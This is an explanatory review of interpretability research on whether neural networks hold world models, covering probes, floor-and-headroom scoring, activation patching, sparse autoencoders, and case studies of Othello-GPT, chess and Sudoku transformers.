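# How early findings of world models and planning inside neural networks have held up

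## What the early claims said and how such claims are tested

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit the data, so nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. A network that predicts the next move in a board game may have learned which moves tend to follow which, or it may keep track of the board and work out the legal moves from that. Researchers call such a record a *world model*, meaning an internal representation of the state of what the data describe, which the network uses to make its predictions.

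Since about 2018, researchers have reported world models in very different networks. Networks that learned to navigate developed units resembling grid cells, the brain cells that mammals use to track their position. Othello-GPT, which was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, appeared to represent the state of the board. Language models appeared to represent the coordinates of cities and the dates of events. Other claims concerned *look-ahead*, meaning that a network computes information about future moves or states and uses it to choose its present output. Researchers found signs of it in networks that play chess or solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in language models that write rhyming verse. In a few early studies, however, networks that predicted taxi routes or planetary orbits well seemed to have no coherent map or physical law behind their predictions.

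All of these claims depend on a small set of methods, and much of the later argument is about what those methods can show.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are *transformers*, the design behind today's chatbots. Take the prompt "The capital of France is". A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its *attention* part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can take in something from "France". Its *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it:

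new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel that every part of the network reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, and "Paris" should get the highest probability.

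*Activations* are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They change with each input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Recurrent networks, such as those in the navigation and Sokoban studies, carry activations forward from one time step to the next, but researchers can examine these networks with much the same tools.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) draws on mainstream philosophical theories of representation to give three conditions for saying that some of these activations represent something, such as the state of a board or a city's location. The activations must carry information about the thing, they must influence the network's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and it must be possible for them to be wrong about the thing. Many early claims had good evidence only that the activations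 carried the information.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which that quantity is known, saves the activations, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on activations from the language model BERT to tell whether a word is inside a relative clause (such as "that the critics admire" in "the author that the critics admire is famous").

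Those probes were linear. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. It cannot detect some properties, such as whether exactly one of two activations is high, because no weighted sum separates those cases from the ones where both are high or both are low. A *nonlinear probe*, usually a small neural network, can separate them.

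But a more powerful probe may compute the property from raw information in the activations, even if the network itself does not. Barez and colleagues cite a proof that, with a flexible enough mapping, researchers can match even a randomly initialised network to almost any algorithm. They recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with probes on random representations.

Even a simple, accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

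### Floors, ceilings and headroom

There is a second problem with probes, which concerns the score itself. If a probe scores 0.6, is that high? It depends on how well one could have done without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a probe-like predictor reaches from simple properties of the input alone, such as the letters in a place name. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

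(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 1 means that the probe reaches the highest possible score, 0 means that it only matches the simple predictor, and a negative share means that it does worse. Only a share above 0 shows that the network has added something, either by computing on the input or by using knowledge from its training.

For numerical quantities the usual score is R², the fraction of the variation in the quantity that the predictions account for. If T is the quantity and O the simple properties, Garg defines the floor as

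floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The formula gives the fraction of the total variation in T that knowing O removes, on average. The ceiling uses the same formula with the full input in place of O.

Garg's probes of scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, show how much raw scores can mislead. The target was a statistic that depends partly on how deeply the laboratory sequenced each cell and partly on real biological variation. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but sequencing depth alone gave a floor of 0.60 on the first and only 0.13 on the second. The ceiling was 0.97 on both, so the probe had recovered 57% of the gap between floor and ceiling on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

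A probe score can also fall while the network's representation stays as good as before. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then shifted the data so that the studies became noisier. For the largest transformer, the probe score for a key intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the score fell because the data were noisier.

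Sometimes a probe has almost no room to outperform a predictor that sees only the text. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on the chatbot Llama-2-Chat could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's simple predictor, which saw only short sequences of words and letters from the conversations, reached 0.92 to 0.98. Chatbots had role-played the users, and their wording revealed the attributes. Garg concludes that such accuracies neither show that the model represents its user nor rule it out.

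A weakness of the method is that its result depends on which simple properties are chosen. A longer list raises the floor and shrinks the network's apparent contribution, so Garg recommends declaring the list before looking at any probe scores, or reporting results for several increasingly rich lists. The ceiling can also be hard to set, because it is unclear how well anyone could predict, for example, a city's coordinates from its name. For published language-model probes of this kind, Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can understate a positive share but never inflate it.

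### Interventions and activation patching

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change the activations while the network runs and see whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. This is an *intervention*. The crudest kind is ablation, which switches part of the network off. A more precise kind uses a probe as a guide. If a linear probe reads a property along direction w, a researcher can delete that component from the activation vector h:

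new h = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Researchers can also reverse the information rather than delete it, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with relative clauses. In "the author that the critics admire is famous", the verb "is" stands outside the clause and has to agree with "author". If BERT relies on the clause boundary, then changing its activations to wrongly mark the verb's position as inside the clause should cause more agreement errors, and changing them in the opposite direction should cause fewer. The results matched this prediction. The specific pattern matters because a large enough change to the activations will alter any network's output somehow.

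A null result is harder to interpret. Networks often hold the same information in several places, and Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after a deletion does not show that the network was not using the information.

*Activation patching* replaces a network's activations on one input with those from another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the network on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again, but swaps in the saved France activations at a single place in the network. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that place carries information that matters for the answer. Repeating the swap at many places maps where the information travels.

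Such a map is easy to overinterpret. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful patch shows only that changing one part of the network is enough to shift the output. The network might produce the same answer by another route if that part were missing.

### Features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for. An open-ended search is difficult because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, directions in activation space with a recognisable meaning.

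A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A vector of 512 numbers might get a dictionary of 4,096 features, of which a few dozen are active at a time. Training minimises the error in rebuilding the original vector plus a penalty on feature activity:

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of feature activations)

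where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The best-known product of this method is a feature that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount, it became active when a text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and also for pictures of the bridge. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by declaring that it was the bridge.

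Beckmann and Queloz take seriously the objection that any system that predicts well must contain internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. A correlate becomes a candidate for a representation once it plays a causal part in the system's success, and the intervention tests whether it does.

A *transcoder* applies the same idea to a computation instead of a state. It learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features, so each feature links something the MLP detects to something it writes. In the capital-city example, one feature might respond to "France" together with "capital" and add "Paris" to the residual stream. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write to the outputs of later MLPs. Researchers use these transcoders to draw graphs of which features influenced which on a single prompt. The graphs describe a replacement model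 with the attention patterns held fixed, so researchers need to check them by intervening on the original network.

### Four levels of claim

"The network has a world model" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another. Four levels need separate grades:

- **Readout.** A probe can read the information from the activations, with a score above the floor.
- **Use.** The network relies on the information to produce its output. This takes interventions.
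- **Mechanism.** Researchers know how the network computes the information and turns it into an output, down to the parts involved and the order in which they act.
- **Extension.** The finding holds in other networks, or supports a wider conclusion, for instance about language models in general.

Joshi and colleagues make similar distinctions, using the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If activations at one layer predict refusal, one can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, one can say that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that *the* refusal mechanism has been found, or that the effect will survive new kinds of attack. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the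 evidence behind them. They blame loose vocabulary more than bad experiments. For example, some readers take "encodes" to mean that a probe worked, while others think it means that the network depends on the information.

A finding about one network can fail to hold even in a nearly identical one. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia-14M, a very small language model, learns to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. Versions trained from different random starts improved along almost the same course, but the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that mattered most were in different layers. Other properties may carry over better. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks heads that attend to the preceding token in Pythia models of four sizes. These heads developed at consistent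 times across random starts, and the timing was strongly correlated across sizes. A claim about "language models" therefore has to specify which properties the models are supposed to share.

### Four outcomes, and which claims get tested

Later work can affect an early claim in four ways. The claim is *reproduced* if others get the same result. It is *revised* if the result stands but later work describes it differently, for example by finding that the network stores the same information in another form. It is *narrowed* if the result holds in fewer cases than the first study claimed, such as fewer inputs or networks. It is *overturned* if the evidence no longer supports it. To take an example not covered below, neurons that respond to a single class of image once looked like a promising way to understand image-recognition networks, but according to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), their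 selectivity is a side effect of training.

A paper can hold up at one level and fail at another. Other groups may reproduce its probe scores but revise its account of the mechanism and overturn its conclusion about networks in general. A single verdict on the paper would hide these differences.

The cases that follow are influential first claims that drew substantial follow-up work, so a tally of their outcomes can't be used to estimate how often findings of this kind fail. The direction of the bias is hard to know. Striking claims attract critics, which should raise the share that later work narrows or overturns, but researchers also want to build on solid claims, which should raise the share that holds up. Claims that nobody went back to are missing altogether. The first reports were also selective, since, as Barez and colleagues complain, papers in this field often present hand-picked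 examples and leave out the failures.

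## Othello: whether the network represents the board

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, two of each colour on opposite diagonals, and Black moves first. Players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. Each new disc must flank at least one enemy disc, meaning that a straight, unbroken line of enemy discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) runs from it to another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips all the flanked discs. A player without a legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

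A list of moves shows where each disc landed but not its current colour, because it may have flipped several times since. The legal moves depend on the current colours, so a network that is given only lists of moves and predicts legal ones must either track the flips or use some substitute for tracking them.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained such a network, called Othello-GPT. It is a transformer with eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Each of the 60 playable squares is one token, so a game is a sequence of up to 60 tokens. The network received no rules and no board, and its starting weights did not encode which squares are adjacent. The main version learned from 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random. A second version learned from about 140,000 human championship games.

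The top prediction of the network trained on synthetic games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on games that never opened at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. This network still made errors only 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen.

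They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes did poorly. Their accuracy on the synthetic version was 0.769 to 0.796, depending on the layer, compared with 0.711 to 0.733 on an untrained network. A probe would score about 0.75 if it separated empty squares from occupied ones and then guessed the colour, since on average a little under half of the squares are empty.

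The nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, reached accuracies of 0.887 to 0.983. On the untrained network their accuracy stayed below 0.75, so they were not simply computing the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Changing the board inside the network

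To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a position, chose one square and defined an altered board on which that square's disc had the other colour. Then they adjusted the activations x in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board:

new x = x − α × (gradient of L with respect to x)

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in every layer from a chosen starting point onwards, because after a single edit, later layers would still take in information from activations that carry the old board. Starting around the middle of the network worked best, because the earliest layers do not yet represent the board reliably, and starting near the end leaves too few layers to turn the new board into new moves.

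If the altered board has N legal moves, the N moves that the network rates highest should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves among those N plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, scored against the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is stronger because the network cannot have learned what usually follows such a board, so it must have computed the moves from the edited information.

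The same technique can show which squares matter for a given prediction. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how much the network's probability for a move fell. In the synthetic version, the squares with large effects were nearly always the ones that make the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network that imitates players trying to win.

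### "Black and white" or "mine and yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) soon overturned the claim that the representation was nonlinear. It used the same trained network and changed only the labels. Its linear probe classified each square as "mine" (holding a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (holding an opponent's disc) or empty, instead of black, white or empty. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.909 in the first layer to a peak of 0.996. With the old labels, the paper's linear probes never exceeded 0.75.

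Two moves are enough to show why. Black opens at C5 and flips the white disc on D5. White replies at E6 and flips the black disc on E5. The disc on C5 is black throughout. But after the first move White is about to play, so C5 is "yours", and after the second Black is about to play, so C5 is "mine". Suppose the network stores the owner of the disc as a number o, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then o changes sign after every move even though the colour stays the same. To get from o to the colour, one also needs to know whose turn it is. Let s be +1 if Black is about to play and −1 if White is. For the square C5, there are four cases:

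| Disc on C5 | About to play | s | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 |
| White | Black | +1 | −1 |

The disc is black exactly when o × s = +1, and no weighted sum can reproduce this product. A linear probe would need weights a and b and a threshold c such that a·o + b·s is above c in both black cases and below c in both white cases. The two black cases give −a − b > c and a + b > c, which add up to 0 > 2c. The two white cases give a − b < c and −a + b < c, which add up to 0 < 2c. The threshold c would therefore have to be both negative and positive, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and the probes of Li and colleagues probably did this. With the new labels, the answer is o itself, so the probe does not need to compute the product.

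The new labels also suit the game because the rule for a legal move, stated in terms of own and enemy discs, is the same for both players, and the network has to predict moves for both. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads consistent with these labels. Some attended only to the moves of the player about to play, and others only to the opponent's.

The simpler description also made editing simpler. To turn an enemy disc into an own disc, Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector, the probe's "mine" direction for that square, to the residual stream in each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the original method (0.12). They also erased discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Finally, they found a direction for "this disc has just flipped", and removing it cut errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

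Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white are the obvious categories for someone looking at a board, and the failed linear probes had tested only those. They also point out that whether a representation is linear depends on which quantity it is taken to represent. A neuron that holds the square of a distance represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the more natural quantity for computing gravity. They do not see their results as contradicting the first study, and Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers. The representation is nonlinear with respect to colour, but this is because colour is the wrong quantity to test for.

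They also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct set of legal moves was often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. This is the reverse of what we would expect if the network first worked out the board and then the moves. Late in the game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder method may be enough. Edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in this phase (errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11), so the network was still using the board, though perhaps not only the board.

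### Smaller networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained networks with one to eight layers from scratch. In their eight-layer network, the best accuracy of a linear probe was 0.758 with the old labels and 0.995 with the new ones, which confirmed the effect of the labels. Even a network with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time. In one-layer networks, linear probes for the new labels were about as accurate as in the first layer of the eight-layer network, where accuracy was 0.908.

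Hazineh and colleagues got more mixed results from their interventions. They changed the activations at one layer to match a different board and checked whether the output shifted towards the moves for that board. In the eight-layer network, this worked in the middle layers, mostly early in the game, but not in the last two layers, where the probe was near its best. The intervention also worked in a network with four layers and one head, but not in the one-layer networks. The researchers conclude that shallow networks encode the board without using it.

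Editing the board representation had no effect in the one-layer networks, but this is weak evidence that they don't use it. After the only layer, the network just converts activations into move probabilities, so it cannot work out new moves from an edited board. The null result in the last two layers of the large network may have the same cause, and Li and colleagues had already noticed that edits near the end come too late. The experiment does show that a probe can score highest at a point in the network where editing the board representation has no effect on the output.

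### How much of the board the moves give away

Much of a probe's score of 0.75 or even 0.98 may come from information that can be read directly from the list of moves. Garg measured how much by applying the floor and headroom method to the original Othello-GPT. A predictor given only the move number and the square's position is right 62% of the time. Adding whether one of the last four moves was on that square raises this to 66%. The richest predictor uses whether someone has played on the square, who did and how long ago, but never simulates a flip. It reaches 0.80 for black, white and empty, although on occupied squares alone it is right only 64% of the time. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

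Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, so its share of the headroom is

(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.06 / 0.20 = −0.30

The probe does worse than a predictor with no access to the network. The exact value means little, though, because the predictor that sets the floor is more flexible than the probe. When the floor also comes from a linear predictor, the share is −0.07. Garg also gave a linear probe both the placement features and the network's activations, and the activations did not improve its accuracy (the change was −0.001). In both comparisons, a linear probe for colour gets nothing from the network beyond a record of who placed which disc.

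When the squares are labelled "mine" and "yours", the floor is almost the same, at 0.81, but the linear probe scores 0.99 and recovers 92% of the headroom. With these labels, adding the activations to the placement features raises accuracy by 18 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence that the network has computed which discs were flipped, since the flips are the only information the floor leaves out.

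| Study | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 0.76 | not tested | 0.995 |
| Garg | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Floor (who placed each disc, no flips) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

*Best accuracy over all layers, except for Garg, who scored one layer chosen beforehand on separate games.*

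The original claim rested on the nonlinear probe, and Garg's result makes that claim look weaker than it should. Garg's nonlinear probe scored 0.89, recovering 45% of the headroom above the floor. But it was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the first study, and Garg treats the result as a lower bound. Against the same floor, the best score that Li and colleagues reported, 0.983, would recover about nine-tenths of the headroom. The comparison is rough because the test games differ, but it suggests that the original nonlinear probe scores well above the floor and that only the linear black-and-white probe does not.

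Even 0.80 is not the highest possible floor, since a predictor could also approximate the flips with a few rules of thumb.

### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for evidence that does not depend on probes, which can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how a network organizes its information as a whole. They trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello games. With the full synthetic data, fewer than 0.1% of each model's moves were illegal. Pretraining on ordinary text did not help much and often hurt. These results show that many designs can learn to predict legal moves, but they do not show how the models do it.

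The larger claim is that the models achieve "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding", meaning that they can identify the right positions on a board without any labelled examples. Yuan and Søgaard call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies had provided, but their measurement does not support that. They took the activations of two models on Othello games, learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and reported how similar the two sets were after mapping. In the unsupervised version, they learned the map without information about which activations belonged to the same position. The similarities ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. But these figures measure how similar two networks are to each other, and neither network was compared with the board. Two networks that process the same games could be similar because both track the latest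 move, the number of moves so far or whose turn it is.

The compared models also played poorly. For this test, Yuan and Søgaard used versions trained on only 20,000 games. The highest similarity, 97.2%, was between BART and Mistral on synthetic games, where BART predicted an illegal move 31.7% of the time and Mistral 34.4%. The two therefore did not share an accurate representation of the board. The results include no comparison with untrained networks, which would have helped to interpret the similarities.

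### Readout and use

Later work confirmed the central claim of Li and colleagues, that the network represents the board, but revised their account of how it does so. The state of the board can be read from the activations much more accurately than from the moves alone, and a linear probe can read it when squares are labelled "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Later work also reproduced the finding that the network uses this representation to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues changed the network's predictions with a much simpler edit to the activations, and Hazineh and colleagues found the same effect in the middle layers of networks they had trained themselves. The late-game results suggest that the network does not rely on the complete board for every move.

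These grades cover only whether the board can be read out of the network and whether the network uses it. They don't cover how the network computes the board, which later work attributes to many local heuristics, or whether its predictions are consistent across games that lead to the same position, which Vafa and colleagues tested.

The evidence is also narrower than one would expect from the number of papers, because Li, Nanda and Garg all analysed the same network, which was trained on random games. For the version trained on championship games, even the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues reached an accuracy of at most 0.906.

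### Chess

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) asked whether a clear board representation appears only with large sets of random games. Karvonen recounts that Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried their methods on the championship version of Othello-GPT, and suspected that this version had seen too few games. Chess offers far more data, so Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read the games one character at a time, in ordinary notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

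Karvonen later tested a chess network, training one set of linear probes on positions where White was to move and another on positions where Black was. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the problem with the product disappears. For each square, the probes chose between 13 options (six kinds of piece in two colours, or empty). The best probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network of the same size. Since the chess network was trained on human games, this supports the explanation that the Othello championship network had too little data.

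Karvonen did not measure how well a simple predictor could recover the board from the moves alone. In chess that baseline could be high, because the notation names the piece and the square it lands on, and pieces do not change colour. A predictor that records the last piece to land on each square would get much of the board right, though it would miss which squares a piece has left.

The evidence from interventions does not depend on a baseline for probe accuracy. In a 16-layer chess network, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square, but left the list of moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the network usually tried to move the missing piece. The edit also made the positions of other pieces less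 distinct.

Human games have another hidden variable, the strength of the players. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then computed the average difference between activations in strong and weak players' games and added it to the network's activations. In games that started from 20 random moves, this raised the 16-layer network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had made the network predict weak players' moves.

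### Sudoku

The choice of what to probe for also mattered in Sudoku. The puzzle is a grid of 81 cells in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

Kniazev and Fijalkow first trained linear probes to identify the digit in each cell, and accuracy levelled off at 0.8. Probes for which digits a cell could still take were perfect in the middle layers, as were probes for whether a given row, column or box already contained a given digit. A digit can go in a cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, and the directions of the cell probes suggest that the network derives what a cell can take from those three facts. If it builds each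 cell's direction by adding three independent directions of equal length, one for each fact, then the directions for two cells that share only a row should have a cosine similarity of 1/3. The similarity should be 2/3 for cells that share a row and a box, and 0 for unrelated cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33, 0.65 and nearly 0.

Perfect probe scores mean less in Sudoku than in Othello because the input names the cell and digit of every clue. No row can contain a digit twice, so counting the clues that put a 5 in a row is enough to tell whether the row contains one. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no baseline, but one computed from the list of clues would already score 1, so no probe could beat it. The probes show that the network keeps the facts about rows, columns and boxes in an easily readable form and partly loses the contents of single cells, but not that it has computed anything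 absent from the input.

To test whether the network uses the representation, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 puzzles and changed the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to write was already in the same row, column and box. The top prediction changed in 99% of cases. This is weak evidence on its own, because the same edit changed the prediction at least 95% of the time in the earliest layers, before the representation has formed. The targeted digit's score is more informative, as it fell by 9 to 15 points in the first three layers tested and by about 25 at layer 4, where the representation appears.

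When a Sudoku cell has only one option left, the network has already given the right digit the highest of that cell's nine scores by the last layer. A neuron devoted to that cell then becomes active and raises all nine scores, so the network fills that cell next. When two such cells were available, switching off the neuron for the cell the network was about to fill cut the probability of that cell's correct digit by 0.59 and slightly raised the score for the other cell.

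## Othello: how the board is computed and how far the rules are followed

Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to predict legal moves, but these findings do not explain how it computes the board from a list of moves. A person would set up the opening position and update it one move at a time. The network cannot do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers for sequential steps. It also cannot start from the finished board of the previous move, because attention lets each layer read only what lower layers computed for earlier moves. If the board for move 20 is complete after the sixth layer, only the last two layers can read it at move 21, which is too late to build the new board.

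### A bag of local rules

In a 2024 interim report, Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network computes the board state with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board.

Telling whether a square is empty is the easy part, because discs never leave the board and the model only has to check whether anyone has played there. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a companion note to the report, the token for a move marks its own square as occupied, and attention heads in the first layer pass this information to later positions in the move sequence.

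Ownership is harder to compute because discs get flipped. A second companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule involving A4, on the top edge, and the squares below it, B4, C4 and D4. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Such a rule would make sense because a disc on A4 often flips the discs below it, and those discs count as "yours" once the turn passes to the other player. The rule does not need to check whether D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four central squares, which are never empty.

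The network carries out the rule in its first two layers:

1. The token for A4 activates a neuron in the first layer that responds to this move.
2. Three attention heads in the first layer respond to B4 if it appears among the earlier moves, and their signal keeps another first-layer neuron, number 377, inactive. If B4 is still empty, neuron 377 becomes active.
3. Neuron 421 in the second layer receives a positive signal from the move A4 and, if B4 is empty, a larger negative signal from neuron 377. (The note does not trace the check on C4.)
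4. If neuron 421 becomes active, it adds the "yours" directions for B4, C4 and D4 to the residual stream.

The note checks the rule on 50 games. In 13 of them, the move at A4 left B4 or C4 empty or "mine". Of these 13, neuron 421 stayed inactive in exactly the six where at least one of the two squares was empty. In the other seven, both squares were occupied, but at least one disc was "mine" and A4 had flipped discs in some other direction. The neuron became active in these games and pushed the representation of the board the wrong way. Later layers corrected the mistake by the fifth layer at the latest.

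The rule is a useful guess that ignores who owns the discs, and it applies only to this column, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Even where it works, it is a small part of the explanation. In the position where the note first identifies it, neuron 421 accounted for about 37% of the change in the network's reading of C4, and the move at A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the rule explains about 22% (0.37 × 0.60) of the change.

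Lin and colleagues also studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, such as two enemy discs next to the square with one of the player's own discs behind them, and searched for neurons that become active when a pattern for one particular move is present. They scored each neuron by F1, which combines how often the pattern is present when the neuron is active with how often the neuron is active when the pattern is present (1 is perfect). Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers with an F1 above 0.99 covered 75% of the patterns. But switching off one of these neurons lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average.

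The report states that the network might also have learned a single compact algorithm. Fully tracing one rule cannot exclude this, and the companion note leaves open whether the network computes the rest of the board the same way.

### Copying and flipping

Some of the computation looks more general than this. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) studied the attention heads, most of which attend mainly to one player's moves. Maar proposed that these heads copy the owner of each disc from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves at which the disc flipped. The MLP would then only have to add the new disc and flip the flanked ones. Maar calls this the Previous Color Circuit. It would avoid the problem of the unfinished board, because the heads can copy whatever partial board the lower layers have produced for earlier moves, and the next layer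 can improve on it.

To test the idea, Maar reduced the activations to a few directions (mine, yours, flipped and the average activation), passed them through the attention layers and used linear probes to read the owner of each disc. Over 64,000 games, the results matched the probe readings taken after the real attention layers for 81.8% of discs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The match reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Maar describes the circuit as a rough approximation of something more complicated.

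Maar then tested whether single neurons do the flipping. Each candidate rule specified a "yours" disc, a direction, and the number of "mine" discs to flip before reaching it. Maar assigned to each rule the neurons that were more active when it applied. For a given move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set all the others to their average activation. Except in the later layers, the discs that flipped in the network's representation matched the original run no better than when every neuron was set to its average. In those later layers, so many neurons belonged to some rule that much of the layer stayed intact. Maar considers this "mild evidence" against individual neurons performing interpretable rules, but warns that the test covered only one kind of rule and that the code may contain a bug.

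The heuristics account can explain this result fairly easily. If many overlapping rules help determine the right owner of each square, as the 37% share of neuron 421 suggests, then a small group of neurons should not be enough on its own. The experiment is mainly evidence against a simpler account in which each flip has its own few neurons.

### Fitting rules to neurons

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) searched for rules without specifying them in advance. Two of its five authors had also worked on the 2024 report. Singh and colleagues fitted each MLP neuron with a decision tree, a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted activation. The questions were about who owned each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation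 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

The rule-like neurons were concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, after the network has mostly computed the board. The trees also take the true board as their input. They are therefore much better evidence of how neurons use the board to find legal moves than of how the network computes the board.

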